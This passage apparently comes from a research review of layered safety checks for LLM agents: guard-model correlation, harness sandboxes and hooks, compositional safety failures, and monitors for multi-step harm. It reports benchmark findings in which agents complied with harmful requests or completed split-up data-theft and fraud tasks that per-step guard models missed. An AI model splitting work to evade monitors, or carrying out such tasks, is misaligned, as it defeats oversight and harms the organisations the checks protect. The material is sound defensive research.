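Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln P / ln g, where P is the observed joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two guard models this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of a layer. When referrals to a human were counted as misses, all four guard models together equaled 1.65 layers, while the rules plus any one guard model equaled 1.86 to 2.09. A fifth guard model, from a third company, was about as correlated with the others as they were with each other.

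A check's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three guard models had missed.

The reason for the correlation is less clear. Yang cites work by Eckhardt and Lee which showed that separately built programs can fail together because some cases are harder than others. For example, suppose half of harmful actions are obvious and two checks always catch them, but each check misses 40 per cent of the other half. Each check then misses 20 per cent overall. Even if their failures on the hard cases are independent, both checks miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 per cent of harmful actions, twice the 4 per cent predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates (0.2 × 0.2). Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the guard models'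 excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured it.

These results favour combining different kinds of checks over adding more guard models, but they don't prove that rules and guard models fail independently. Yang found no significant correlation between their failures in the main test, but the sample was too small to rule one out. On another team's set of risky commands, every check missed most cases, and the rules and guard models were only about halfway to independence. The rules also missed 53 per cent of the harmful actions in a cloud-services set, and a check that weak adds little protection even if it fails independently.

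*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports one combination of agent and attack in which the model complied every time and the surrounding software blocked every attempt. The paper calls the two outcomes independent events. The case shows that an outer layer can block attacks even when the model fails completely. This is a weaker claim than statistical independence, but it is still a good reason to have the outer layer.

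This arithmetic does not account for an attacker who adapts. Repeated attempts can get past layered checks, just as they can get past a single detector. Yang's test had no such attacker, and *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as a key open question whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

### Layers in working harnesses

Companies have already built layered checks, though where checks belong is still an open question. Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven harnesses and found the most extensive set of checks in OpenAI's Codex, which has four layers.

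Codex's first layer is a file of rules that classifies commands by their opening words as allowed, forbidden or needing approval. A rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the file. The second layer consists of hooks, scripts that run at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call, and can block the next action. If a command needs approval, a separate model session called Guardian reviews the exact command against a written policy. Codex blocks the command if the review times out or returns a malformed answer.

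The fourth layer is an operating-system sandbox, with versions for Linux, macOS and Windows. It can restrict access to files and the network, and it keeps Codex's own settings and the project's version history read-only even in folders the agent is allowed to write to.

Claude Code has three layers of checks: hooks, a model that classifies the proposed action, and a dialog that asks the user. Its operating-system sandbox is optional. OpenHands can run several analysers on each action and use the most severe verdict, so the agent's rating of its own action can raise the final verdict but never lower it. If an analyser crashes, OpenHands treats the crash as a high-risk verdict.

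Hermes undoes common ways of disguising commands, then searches them for 47 dangerous patterns. A user can turn off all its approval prompts and still be protected against the worst accidents, because twelve patterns stay forbidden, including commands that wipe a disk or shut down the machine.

A second check helps less when the first decides which commands it sees. In Codex, Guardian reviews only commands that need approval, so a harmful command that the rules wrongly allow never reaches it. Suppose the rules allow 10 per cent of harmful commands and send the other 90 per cent to a guard model, which approves a tenth of them. Then 10 + 9 = 19 per cent get through. If both checks reviewed every command, either could block it, and their failures were independent, only 1 per cent would get through. The sandbox still limits what those commands can do, which is a good reason to have a last layer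 that does not depend on the earlier verdicts.

Barbaste and colleagues read source code and did not test safety, so their study shows what developers chose to build but not how well it works. Those choices also vary a lot. Hermes, one of the largest harnesses in the study, has no operating-system isolation of its own, though it can run commands in containers or on other machines. Mini-SWE-agent's only built-in safety controls are an optional confirmation mode and limits on things like steps, cost and time.

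### SafeHarness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, describe a research system that connects its layers, so that a detection in one place makes the others stricter. Its four layers follow the stages of an agent's loop:

1. An input filter removes hidden characters and suspected instructions from incoming text, including tool results, and labels each piece with its source and a level of trust.
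2. A verifier scores each proposed tool call with fixed rules. It approves low scores, blocks high ones and sends the rest to a guard model. If the guard model is uncertain, a further prompt asks whether the call came from the user's request or from an injected instruction.
3. A permission layer sorts tools into five risk levels, from read-only to destructive, and limits how often and for how long the agent may use each one. It also checks that nobody has altered a tool's description.
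4. A recovery layer saves the agent's files and memory every few steps. After a confirmed attack, it restores the last saved state and takes away the riskiest remaining class of tools. Five safe actions in a row earn back one level.

A monitor also tracks the last 20 actions. If more than 30 per cent of them involved a violation, every later call goes to the guard model, including those the rules would have approved. A series of borderline actions can therefore trigger a stricter response even if no single one would.

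Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks, with and without attacks, using the DeepSeek-V3.2 model in three agent designs. They compared it with an unprotected agent, an agent with safety instructions in its prompt, and two systems that filter or audit from outside the agent's loop. The table omits the two external systems, which had more unsafe behaviour than the prompt instructions in all three designs. It shows results for the model's faster mode, without extended reasoning.

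| Agent design | Protection | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed | Completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 51.2% | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| Single agent | Safety instructions | 40.7% | 94.7% | 55.7% |
| Single agent | SafeHarness | 28.7% | 94.3% | 67.5% |
| Agent with a critic | None | 45.0% | 86.5% | 48.1% |
| Agent with a critic | Safety instructions | 31.9% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
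| Agent with a critic | SafeHarness | 26.3% | 77.9% | 59.4% |
| Agent with a long-term memory | None | 62.0% | 95.3% | 33.9% |
| Agent with a long-term memory | Safety instructions | 54.2% | 95.3% | 41.9% |
| Agent with a long-term memory | SafeHarness | 39.2% | 95.1% | 56.5% |

SafeHarness had the least unsafe behaviour in every design, although more than a quarter of runs were still unsafe. It barely reduced the number of tasks completed by the single agent and the agent with a memory.

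The results are less favourable to SafeHarness for the agent with a critic, a second model that reviews each action. Lin and colleagues attribute this agent's lower completion rate to blocked unsafe actions. But it completed more tasks safely under attack with plain safety instructions than with SafeHarness, which cut completion from 81.5 to 69.5 per cent even without an attack. For this design, a paragraph of safety instructions in the prompt was arguably a better choice than SafeHarness's four layers.

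The study compared whole systems and did not remove one layer at a time, so it can't show how much each layer or the feedback between them contributed. The feedback may also make the layers more likely to fail together. The verifier sends the next call to a guard model when the input filter flags an injection, but if the filter misses one, the verifier stays in its normal mode and may approve the resulting call by rule alone.

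A related weakness in the scoring is that GPT-4o-mini served both as the guard model inside SafeHarness and as the judge of the finished runs, so a harmful action it missed during a run may also have been scored as safe afterwards. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such models may share blind spots. They also tested SafeHarness only with simulated tools and without attackers who adapted to the defence. With real tools, the recovery layer could restore a deleted file but could not recall a sent email.

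### Pi's case against partial protection

Pi, an open-source harness, deliberately leaves out most of these layers. Barbaste and colleagues quote the argument in its July 2026 documentation that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", meaning a limit that holds no matter what the software inside it does.

Added protection may lead people to take more risks. Suppose a new check cuts the chance of a destructive command from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so the user feels safe enough to switch the agent from a copy of a database to the live one, where such a command would do ten times as much damage. The expected loss is then two and a half times what it was before.

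Pi's current security page tells users to treat every command the model writes as untrusted. It warns that watching the transcript, reviewing changes and marking a project as trusted do not create a boundary. Marking a project as trusted, for example, controls which of its extensions and settings Pi loads at startup but does not limit what the agent can do afterwards.

The page recommends running all of Pi inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox, with only the files and credentials the task needs. A user can instead isolate only the built-in tools, but Pi's setup guide warns that this leaves the main program and other extensions unconstrained. A user could easily mistake this partial boundary for a full one.

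Pi's argument depends on how users respond to protection, and its documentation has no measurements of that. It is still a good argument against presenting a list of forbidden commands as a sandbox, but not against layers in general. Pi's own page also recommends backups, short-lived credentials and reviewing changes, as long as nobody treats them as a replacement for isolation.

Isolation isn't enough for every agent either. The office agent has to send email, and a container that allows email also allows leaks by email. AISI's sandbox held, but the agents inside it misused the internet access they had been given. A designer can accept most of Pi's case by stating which layer is the boundary and describing the others as ways to reduce accidents.

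### Overlap, cost and responsibility

More layers mean more code, more delay and more interruptions. Barbaste and colleagues found that a built-in sandbox is among the components that need the most code, and that harnesses with more safety machinery add more friction to the agent's actions. Extra code can also contain flaws, and it makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. The best reply is that only the layer serving as the boundary has to meet that standard.

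Running cheap checks first can save money, but the effect on safety depends on whether those checks only reject calls or also approve them. SafeHarness runs its permission check before its verifier, so it doesn't run the guard model on calls the agent has no permission to make. This doesn't reduce safety, because those calls would have failed anyway. Cheap rules that approve calls can reduce safety, because any harmful call they approve skips the guard model. SafeHarness also uses such rules, as do many systems designed to avoid a model call for every file read.

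Some overlap is waste, as with the cloud rules that caught nothing new. Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled stack, which would reveal a redundant layer before a company pays to maintain it. Overlap still has some value if a layer might be offline or misconfigured, but a test in which every layer is working won't measure that value.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when the layers belong to different companies. Omnigent, a program from Databricks, coordinates other companies' harnesses and adds its own policies and sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues report that Omnigent runs Claude Code inside Omnigent's sandbox but relies on Codex's built-in one. A company that uses both through Omnigent might assume that one sandbox covers everything and not notice if someone loosened Codex's settings.

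Hermes handles this problem sensibly. It skips its search for dangerous commands when a command runs inside a container, because the container should limit the damage. If the container can reach a folder on the user's own machine, Hermes runs the search anyway. The code leaves out a layer of checking only while the assumption that justifies leaving it out holds.

Human review is the layer whose role is most often left vague. In Yang's study, one guard model referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those referrals count as caught and 9.8 per cent if they don't. The lower figure applies to a real agent only if somebody reviews the referrals before the action goes ahead, so a designer who relies on it has to name that person and make the action wait for an answer.

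## Do safe parts make a safe agent?

Testing each skill, tool and subagent once takes much less work than retesting the whole agent whenever one of them changes. But it is enough only if parts that are safe separately are also safe together. The argument for building constraints into the parts depends on this being true at least most of the time. If it is often false, there is more reason to check plans, calls or whole runs.

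### The smallest counterexample

Suppose the office agent has one subagent that can read customer files but cannot contact outsiders, and another that can email outsiders but cannot open the files. Neither can leak a customer record alone, but if they can exchange messages, the first can pass a record to the second, which can email it to an outsider.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. An agent starts with a set of capabilities, and rules determine what else it can reach. The rule {u, v} → f means that an agent with both u and v can also reach f. The closure of a set, written cl, contains everything the agent can reach by applying the rules as often as possible. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof needs three capabilities and one rule:

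cl({u}) = {u}

cl({v}) = {v}

cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

If f is forbidden, {u} and {v} are both safe, but their union is not.

In this model, the failure comes only from rules that need more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, one of the two agents could already reach alone anything they could reach together. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a capability never makes a safe agent unsafe. A designer who knows the rules can check a group of agents by pooling their capabilities and computing one closure, which is quick even for a large set of rules. This check will miss failures caused by rules that nobody has written down.

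Spera acknowledges that the effect is not new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how separate privileges combine. The paper applies it to agents and concludes that a system relying only on component checks has no guarantee of safety, however carefully people design the components. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because a strict enough component check can work. If the company bans every subagent from contacting outsiders, no combination of subagents can email a customer record to an outsider. But the ban also stops the agent from sending the partner its report.

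The theorem doesn't show how often safe parts combine badly. Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 multi-step tasks from two public benchmarks had at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. That figure doesn't measure how often the result is forbidden, because such steps are a normal part of useful work. In Spera's travel example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check.

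The model also doesn't include quantities, so it leaves out cumulative failures, such as a robot making four calls that each pass a check but together exceed its budget.

### Leaks that appear when systems are joined

Computer security researchers found a less obvious version of the problem in the 1980s. They wanted to build large systems for classified information out of smaller ones that they could verify. One definition they considered, deducibility security, requires that a user without clearance can never use what they observe to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

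*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that a related property can fail when secure systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, explains that deducibility security has the same weakness.

For example, suppose component A receives a secret bit s, which is 0 or 1. A picks a random bit a and sends it privately to component B, and B picks a random bit b and sends it privately to A. Then A publicly announces whether s + a + b is odd, and B publicly announces whether a + b is odd.

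Each component is secure alone. An outsider who hears only A's announcement learns nothing about s, because the random bit a may or may not have changed the answer. B's announcement hides the bit it received in the same way. But an outsider who hears both announcements learns s, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A reviewer who looked for dangerous capabilities would probably miss this leak, because neither component does anything suspicious.

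How the components are connected matters a lot. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared systems that run side by side, systems in a chain, and systems that send their outputs back to each other. Security properties such as non-interference generally survive the first two arrangements but often fail with feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that non-interference holds for combined systems without feedback, and described a way to preserve it with feedback.

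The random-bit example has feedback because A and B each use a message from the other. Most agents that delegate also have feedback, because the planner uses a subagent's result to write the next task. A confidentiality test on an isolated subagent is therefore weak evidence about the full agent.

McLean also explains why the usual theory for combining verified parts does not apply here. That theory covers properties that someone can judge from a single run, such as "the agent never emails an outsider", but whether an observer can deduce a secret depends on which other runs were possible. Suppose a programmer simplifies B by always setting b to 0. Every remaining run was also possible before the change, but B's announcement now reveals the private bit it received from A.

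Some stricter properties do survive when components are combined. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. If every component is restrictive, the connected system is too. McLean later proposed a simpler alternative, separability, that also survives feedback. The lesson for agents is to ask whether the property tested in the parts survives when they are combined.

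### Risky pairs of skills

These results don't show how often real components combine badly. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Safe Skills Collide*, using skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Their system, SkillReact, searches each skill's code and instructions for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and using stored credentials. It then looks for ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. For example, a set of skills that can both read files and send data could leak the files.

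Of the 1,520 skills in the study, 869 matched a forbidden combination of capabilities on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact assumes that an agent can use all its installed skills in one session, so it gives each pair every capability that either skill has. On this assumption, 47,075 pairs, or 22.25 per cent, matched at least one forbidden combination. Vetting skills one at a time would miss all of these pairs.

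Many of the matches are false alarms, since the scanner tends to flag too much rather than miss something. For example, it may count a skill as using credentials because its instructions contain the phrase "no API keys needed". Wang and colleagues therefore had a person audit 200 matches, 20 for each forbidden combination. A match was valid if the skills really had the required capabilities and a harmful use was plausible.

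The auditor upheld 39 of the 200 matches. The most common combination, reading files and sending data, was valid in 2 of 20 cases. After weighting the combinations by how often they occur, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2 per cent of matches are valid (95 per cent confidence interval, 11.3 to 27.4 per cent).

This figure is not the share of pairs that are risky. One pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches, of which about 14,400 should be valid. If every risky pair had exactly one valid match, 6.8 per cent of all 211,575 pairs would be risky. The share is probably smaller, because some forbidden combinations contain others, so one pair can have several valid matches. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is about 4 per cent, assuming that a pair's matches are either all valid or all invalid.

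Even 4 per cent adds up for someone who installs many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so ten skills picked at random from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average.

The true uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval. When a language model relabelled the capabilities of 50 skills, its agreement with the scanner averaged only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For reading files, it was 0.03. The audit removes false matches from the estimate, but it cannot restore harmless skills that the scanner excluded or find risky pairs that it missed. The sample is also incomplete, because Wang and colleagues could not download most of the 5,128 skills they tried.

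The audit itself has a weakness, because one person made the final decisions after seeing the verdicts of two language models. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 matches, and the auditor accepted all 159 shared verdicts. The models may have been right about all of these matches, or the auditor may have trusted them too much. Wang and colleagues recommend adding a second auditor and having people decide before they see the models' verdicts.

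SkillReact can also run a check when a user installs a new skill. It pools the new skill's capabilities with those of the skills already installed, then blocks the installation or warns the user if the new skill completes a forbidden combination. The check takes less than a millisecond, but if about four in five matches are false, users will probably learn to ignore the warnings. Wang and colleagues also suggest stopping skills from sharing data unless the user allows it. This seems more promising because it breaks the dangerous combination while leaving both skills installed.

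### What models do with a risky pair

A risky pair causes harm only if the model uses it in the risky way. To test whether models would, Wang and colleagues directly asked them to download a script from the internet and run it, which can install malicious software. They ran Claude models in Claude Code with permission prompts turned off, and counted the commands the models issued, whether or not the commands would have worked.

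Given 13 pairs of real skills that together had the necessary capabilities, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence in 36 of 39 trials and partly complied in the other three, issuing only the download. The researchers then repeated the test in a cleaner environment, with nine trials per model. Haiku issued the full sequence every time, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other companies had no tools, so the researchers judged their written replies. These models fully complied in between one and all nine of their trials.

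These differences show that the model matters a lot. To test whether the skills also matter, Wang and colleagues gave the six non-Claude models the same request and varied only the installed skills.

| Installed skills | Trials in which the models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
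| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and the risky pair of skills did no worse than an unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that a combination of skills determines what an agent can do, but whether the agent does it depends on the model.

The first half of that conclusion depends on the harness. An agent with an unrestricted shell tool can already download and run a script, so installing two more skills doesn't give it that ability. Checking combinations of skills is more useful if the harness has no such general-purpose tool or tightly sandboxes it.

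The trials were also narrow because the models received an explicit harmful request, whereas the main worry is that combining safe parts will cause harm nobody asked for. In an earlier batch of trials that described capabilities abstractly, the researchers also tried injected instructions, and the models issued no forbidden calls in 27 attempts. SkillReact is therefore good evidence that risky pairs exist, but weak evidence that they make agents behave worse.

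### Updates that are safe one at a time

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines harm that occurs without a harmful request. It covers agents that improve themselves by updating their memory, instructions, skills and tools after completing tasks. Even if a developer tests each update before accepting it, two accepted updates can still conflict.

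In their example, everyone in an authorised group can access the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, because he must be in the group and the account must be on the list. Together they do, although neither was meant to allow this.

Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates to different components. For each request, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a compositional failure when the agent broke a safety rule with both updates but was safe in the other three runs and could still do its task with either update alone. They used existing methods to generate the updates and included no attacks, so the failures did not depend on anyone trying to cause harm. They also built a monitor to catch such failures.

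| Benchmark | Qualifying cases | Failures without the monitor | Failures with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Here the request stayed the same and the combination changed the outcome, unlike in the SkillReact control. The two results are compatible because a model willing to obey a harmful request doesn't need a special combination of skills to do harm, while an agent with an ordinary task may do harm only when its parts interact.

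Testing every pair would still miss some failures. Zhang and colleagues found 18 cases in which the agent was safe with each of three updates alone and with every pair, but unsafe with all three. Fifteen of these came from 138 qualifying cases in AgentDojo, and three from 578 in Agent Security Bench.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the percentages are not estimates for deployed agents. All the AgentDojo cases used variants of a single refund calculation and drew on eleven updates, so many of the 22 failures may be repetitions of the same problem. Every experiment ran the agent on the same model, Qwen3-32B. The study shows that these failures happen without an attacker, but the rate could be very different in other settings.

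Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent has n stored items of each of three types: memories, instructions and tools. The number of ways to combine two or three items of different types is

3n² + n³

Ten items of each type give 1,300 combinations, and a hundred of each give 1.03 million. An agent that keeps learning adds new combinations with every update.

The monitor avoids this by keeping a map of items that are likely to affect the same action. When an update changes an item, the monitor searches only the nearby part of the map for new combinations, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. During a task, the monitor tracks which items are in use. Once all items in a mapped combination are in use for the same decision, a safety check runs before the action takes effect.

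The monitor checked between 20 and 34 per cent of actions, which added about 20 to 33 seconds per task, and left three failures in total. Checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds and left one. Another method, SHE, retests the whole harness after each update and left 12, probably because a test run covers only the combinations that come up in it, so a dangerous one may first appear later.

The monitor is a promising way to decide when to run a safety check. It is less clear how well the check would identify unsafe actions, because it used the same criteria the benchmarks used to score the agent. A company would have to write its own criteria, which would probably miss more unsafe actions. The monitor also runs no check on combinations missing from its map.

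### When safety does compose

Engineers often build reliable systems from separately tested parts by giving each part a contract, as Soteria does for tools. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to options. In its main example, an agent must cross a labyrinth with lava in some of the rooms, and each room has its own trained option.

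Each option c has a contract with four parts: the entry conditions I, which are the states where it may start; the exit conditions F, which are the states where it should finish; a time limit T; and a minimum success probability p. The option meets its contract if

P(reach F within T steps, starting from s) ≥ p  for every state s in I

The options must also fit together. For any two options, either all or none of the exit states of one must be valid entry states for the other. Otherwise, an option could finish correctly in a state from which the next option cannot start.

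A planner can then treat each option as a single step that succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails. Neary and colleagues prove that if every option meets its contract, the real agent succeeds at least as often as this simplified model predicts. For example, if three options in a row each have a minimum probability of 0.99, the agent completes all three with a probability of at least

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970

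This multiplication doesn't require the options' failures to be independent, because the second option succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time from every state where the first can successfully finish.

An average success rate would not be enough. Suppose an option can start from 50 positions, always succeeds from 49 of them, and succeeds half the time from the last one. Its average success rate is 99 per cent, but if the previous option always finishes in that last position, it will fail half the time. Both options would have passed ordinary tests when run separately, and the failure would appear only when someone joined them.

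The cars in HMARL-CBF are a simpler case of the same idea. Every option is meant to keep the car within the same safety limits, so each one ends in a state from which any other can safely start. The safety proof therefore holds whichever option the planner picks.

Contracts also let the planner set requirements for the parts. If the whole task must succeed with a probability of 0.95, three equally reliable options need about 0.983 each, while twenty need about 0.997. Neary and colleagues' method calculates the lowest requirements that would meet the target, then trains the options to meet them. If an option still falls short when its training budget runs out, the method recalculates and may plan a route through other rooms or require more from the remaining options. If no plan can meet the target, it reports that.

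An option's contract can be reused in a new task, which recovers some of the effort that testing parts is meant to save. In one experiment, the method combined previously trained options for a new environment and correctly predicted that they would meet the requirement there. It did this without any training or trial runs in the new environment.

The guarantee depends on knowing the minimum probabilities, and nobody can know them exactly for a learned option. Neary and colleagues estimate them by running each option many times from its entry states. To be 95 per cent confident that an option succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time from one entry state, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. Testing 50 entry states this way would take nearly 15,000 runs. A robot's position can vary continuously, so a tester can only sample the possible states and may miss a bad one.

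A contract also has to cover harm done during the task. In the labyrinth, touching lava ends the task in failure, so an agent that succeeds has avoided the lava. But a research subagent could return an accurate summary after putting customer names into a search engine. Under a contract that described only the summary, this would count as a success.

For language-model agents, the hardest requirement to meet is probably that a contract hold for every permitted input. Suppose the office agent has a skill that removes customer names from a report, followed by an email tool that accepts only reports without such names. If the skill succeeds on 99 per cent of test documents, that figure is an average over documents someone chose, and an attacker can look for documents on which the skill fails.

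A call check that searches outgoing emails for names on the customer list can make the guarantee less dependent on the skill. The check blocks any email with a listed name that the skill missed, so the skill's success rate mainly affects how often the report gets through. A passage that identifies a customer without naming them would still reach the partner.

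## Which check can see a harm spread over many steps?

A search for customer names checks each email separately. Suppose the office agent answers several questions from the partner over a week, and each reply gives one detail about an unnamed customer, such as its region, its industry or the size of its last order. Every email passes the search, but a reader who has all the replies may be able to work out who the customer is. A check needs a record of the earlier emails to stop the last one.

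Delayed harms differ in what a check has to remember, and this affects where the check can go.

### Three kinds of delayed harm

Some harm accumulates in small amounts, and only the total breaks the limit, as with the robot whose four certified calls could together exceed its budget. A check for this kind of harm has to keep a running total. In the email example, it could count the customers who still match the details sent so far. If the company has 1,000 customers and each detail rules out two-thirds of those remaining, six details leave about one. The check could block any reply that would bring the count below, say, 20.

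The total has to include the risk from every subagent, and the risk of a given step may rise during a run. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a workshop paper, proposes that an agent can move its surroundings into a risky state and then become more likely to act riskily. If so, a risk estimate made at the start of a run would be too low for the same step later.

Other harm depends on the order of the steps. If the office agent emails the partner before opening the customer file, nothing has leaked, but if it opens the file first, the email may contain customer records. The check needs to record only whether the agent has opened the file.

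A harm is hardest to detect when only the purpose of the whole sequence reveals it. An employee might ask the agent for a colleague's calendar, then for the colleague's usual train home, then for cafés near the station. The employee could be planning a surprise party or planning to follow the colleague. No total exceeds a limit, and no order of the requests is safer than another. A check would have to judge the purpose of the whole sequence from its content, and even then an employee with either plan might send identical requests.

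Ordinary software can keep a running total or record that an agent opened a file. Judging purpose requires a person or a model, so most tests of delayed harm measure whether models can do it.

### When the model has the whole conversation

*OpenAgentSafety*, a benchmark of more than 350 multi-turn tasks with real tools, found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49 per cent of the tasks that gave it an opportunity to do so, and o3-mini in 73 per cent. Agents therefore often act unsafely in long tasks, but the figures don't show whether the length is the cause.

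Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length directly in *Unsafer in Many Turns*. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, takes 365 harmful tasks that a user could request in one message and spreads each over several messages, 3.2 on average, without changing its goal. Across six models from 2025, this raised the share of attacks that succeeded by an average of 16 percentage points. The increase was 27 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which already complied with most of the single-message requests. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding unrelated tasks between the messages also made attacks more successful.

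In these tests, the models had the full conversation in the prompt, including all the evidence, when they took the last step, but they often failed to connect it. A check needs the whole record to catch this kind of harm, but having it may not be enough.

### When no model has the whole task

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, removed the shared conversation as well. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, cloud storage and a messaging system. The tasks include stealing data, tampering with audit records and committing financial fraud. An agent received each task either whole or as a series of three to nine subtasks. They cleared the conversation after every subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. Only the agent's changes to the company's systems carried over.

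The tests covered seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. A run counted as a refusal if the agent declined any part of the task, and as a full success only if the agent met every condition of the harmful goal.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six models | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Fully completed, six models | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
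| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A separate guard model would not have helped much. Three guard models, shown each subtask without the rest of the task, judged about 97 per cent of the subtasks benign. People who reviewed a sample of 150 agreed with each guard model at least 94 per cent of the time, so the models were mostly right about the individual subtasks. The average task had six subtasks. If each had an independent 3 per cent chance of being flagged, a guard that blocked a task at the first flag would stop 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 per cent, of tasks.

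The fall in refusals is a clearer result than the rise in completed tasks, because smaller steps are easier to carry out as well as less suspicious. When given whole tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B refused less than a quarter but completed only 16 per cent, so most of its failures were not refusals. A small model with its safety training removed refused none of the whole tasks but also completed none.

Refusals accounted for between 3 and 32 per cent of failed split attacks. The rest failed because the agent made mistakes with the company's software. This accidental protection will probably shrink as models improve, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split attacks than smaller models from the same developers. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

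It is less certain how much of the effect comes from clearing the conversation. The study compared whole tasks with split tasks, so it changed both the wording and the memory. Three of the models also ran MT-AgentRisk, where the conversation carries over, and refused 7 to 24 per cent of its split tasks, compared with 2 to 6 per cent in DecompBench. But the tasks differ too, and Kothamasu and colleagues think the pieces in DecompBench are more innocent.

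### Where the pieces meet

Because the conversation was cleared between subtasks, no prompt contained more than one of them. A better guard model inside each conversation would still have had only one innocent-looking subtask to judge. A check could have connected the subtasks only by examining the databases, files and messages they had changed in the shared environment.

This is a strong argument for keeping the record in the systems that agents act on, such as a database's access log, a mail gateway's log or a file server's history. Such a log covers every conversation that touches the system. But it has the weakness that Toyoda and colleagues found in operating-system monitors, which record events without the task they belong to. The logs might show that someone opened the customer file at 10:02 and that an email left at 10:40, with nothing to connect the two.

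DecompBench tested attackers, but an honest planner can probably also hide a harm from safety checks by accident. The study didn't measure this, but its design suggests it. Suppose the office agent's planner starts a new subagent to summarise the sales files, another to turn the summary into a report, and a third to email the report. The third subagent has the report and an address, but doesn't know which files the report came from. Its safety training and any guard model on its conversation have as little information for spotting a harm as the guard models in DecompBench had.

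The honest case is easier to fix, because one harness starts all the subagents. The harness can number the employee's request, attach that number to every handoff and tool call, and keep a single record for the request. The email check can then use that record, which covers all three subagents.

### Monitors that read the whole sequence

The most direct way to use such a record is to have a model read it. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which receive the requests made so far and estimate whether they together serve a harmful goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested nine of that team's prompts alongside other designs.

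The AUC measures how well a monitor separates harmful runs from harmless ones. It is the probability that a random harmful run gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 2025 prompts scored 0.95 and 0.96 on split tasks, but 0.51 and 0.59 on prompt injections.

The next table shows the share of harmful runs that four of the other designs caught at a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor.

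| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 82% |
| The combined intent of everything in the conversation | 96% | No usable setting |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotations that a model picks out of the conversation | 93% | 99.5% |

Reading the whole conversation cuts the share of missed split tasks from 22 per cent to between 4 and 7. It matters even more whether the monitor judges the content of the conversation or the agent's action. In the injection test, the harmless runs contained the same malicious instruction as the harmful ones, but in the harmless runs the agent ignored it. A monitor that rated the content rated both kinds as suspicious, and its false-alarm rate never fell below 63 per cent. A monitor that rated the agent's action could tell whether the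 agent had obeyed the instruction.

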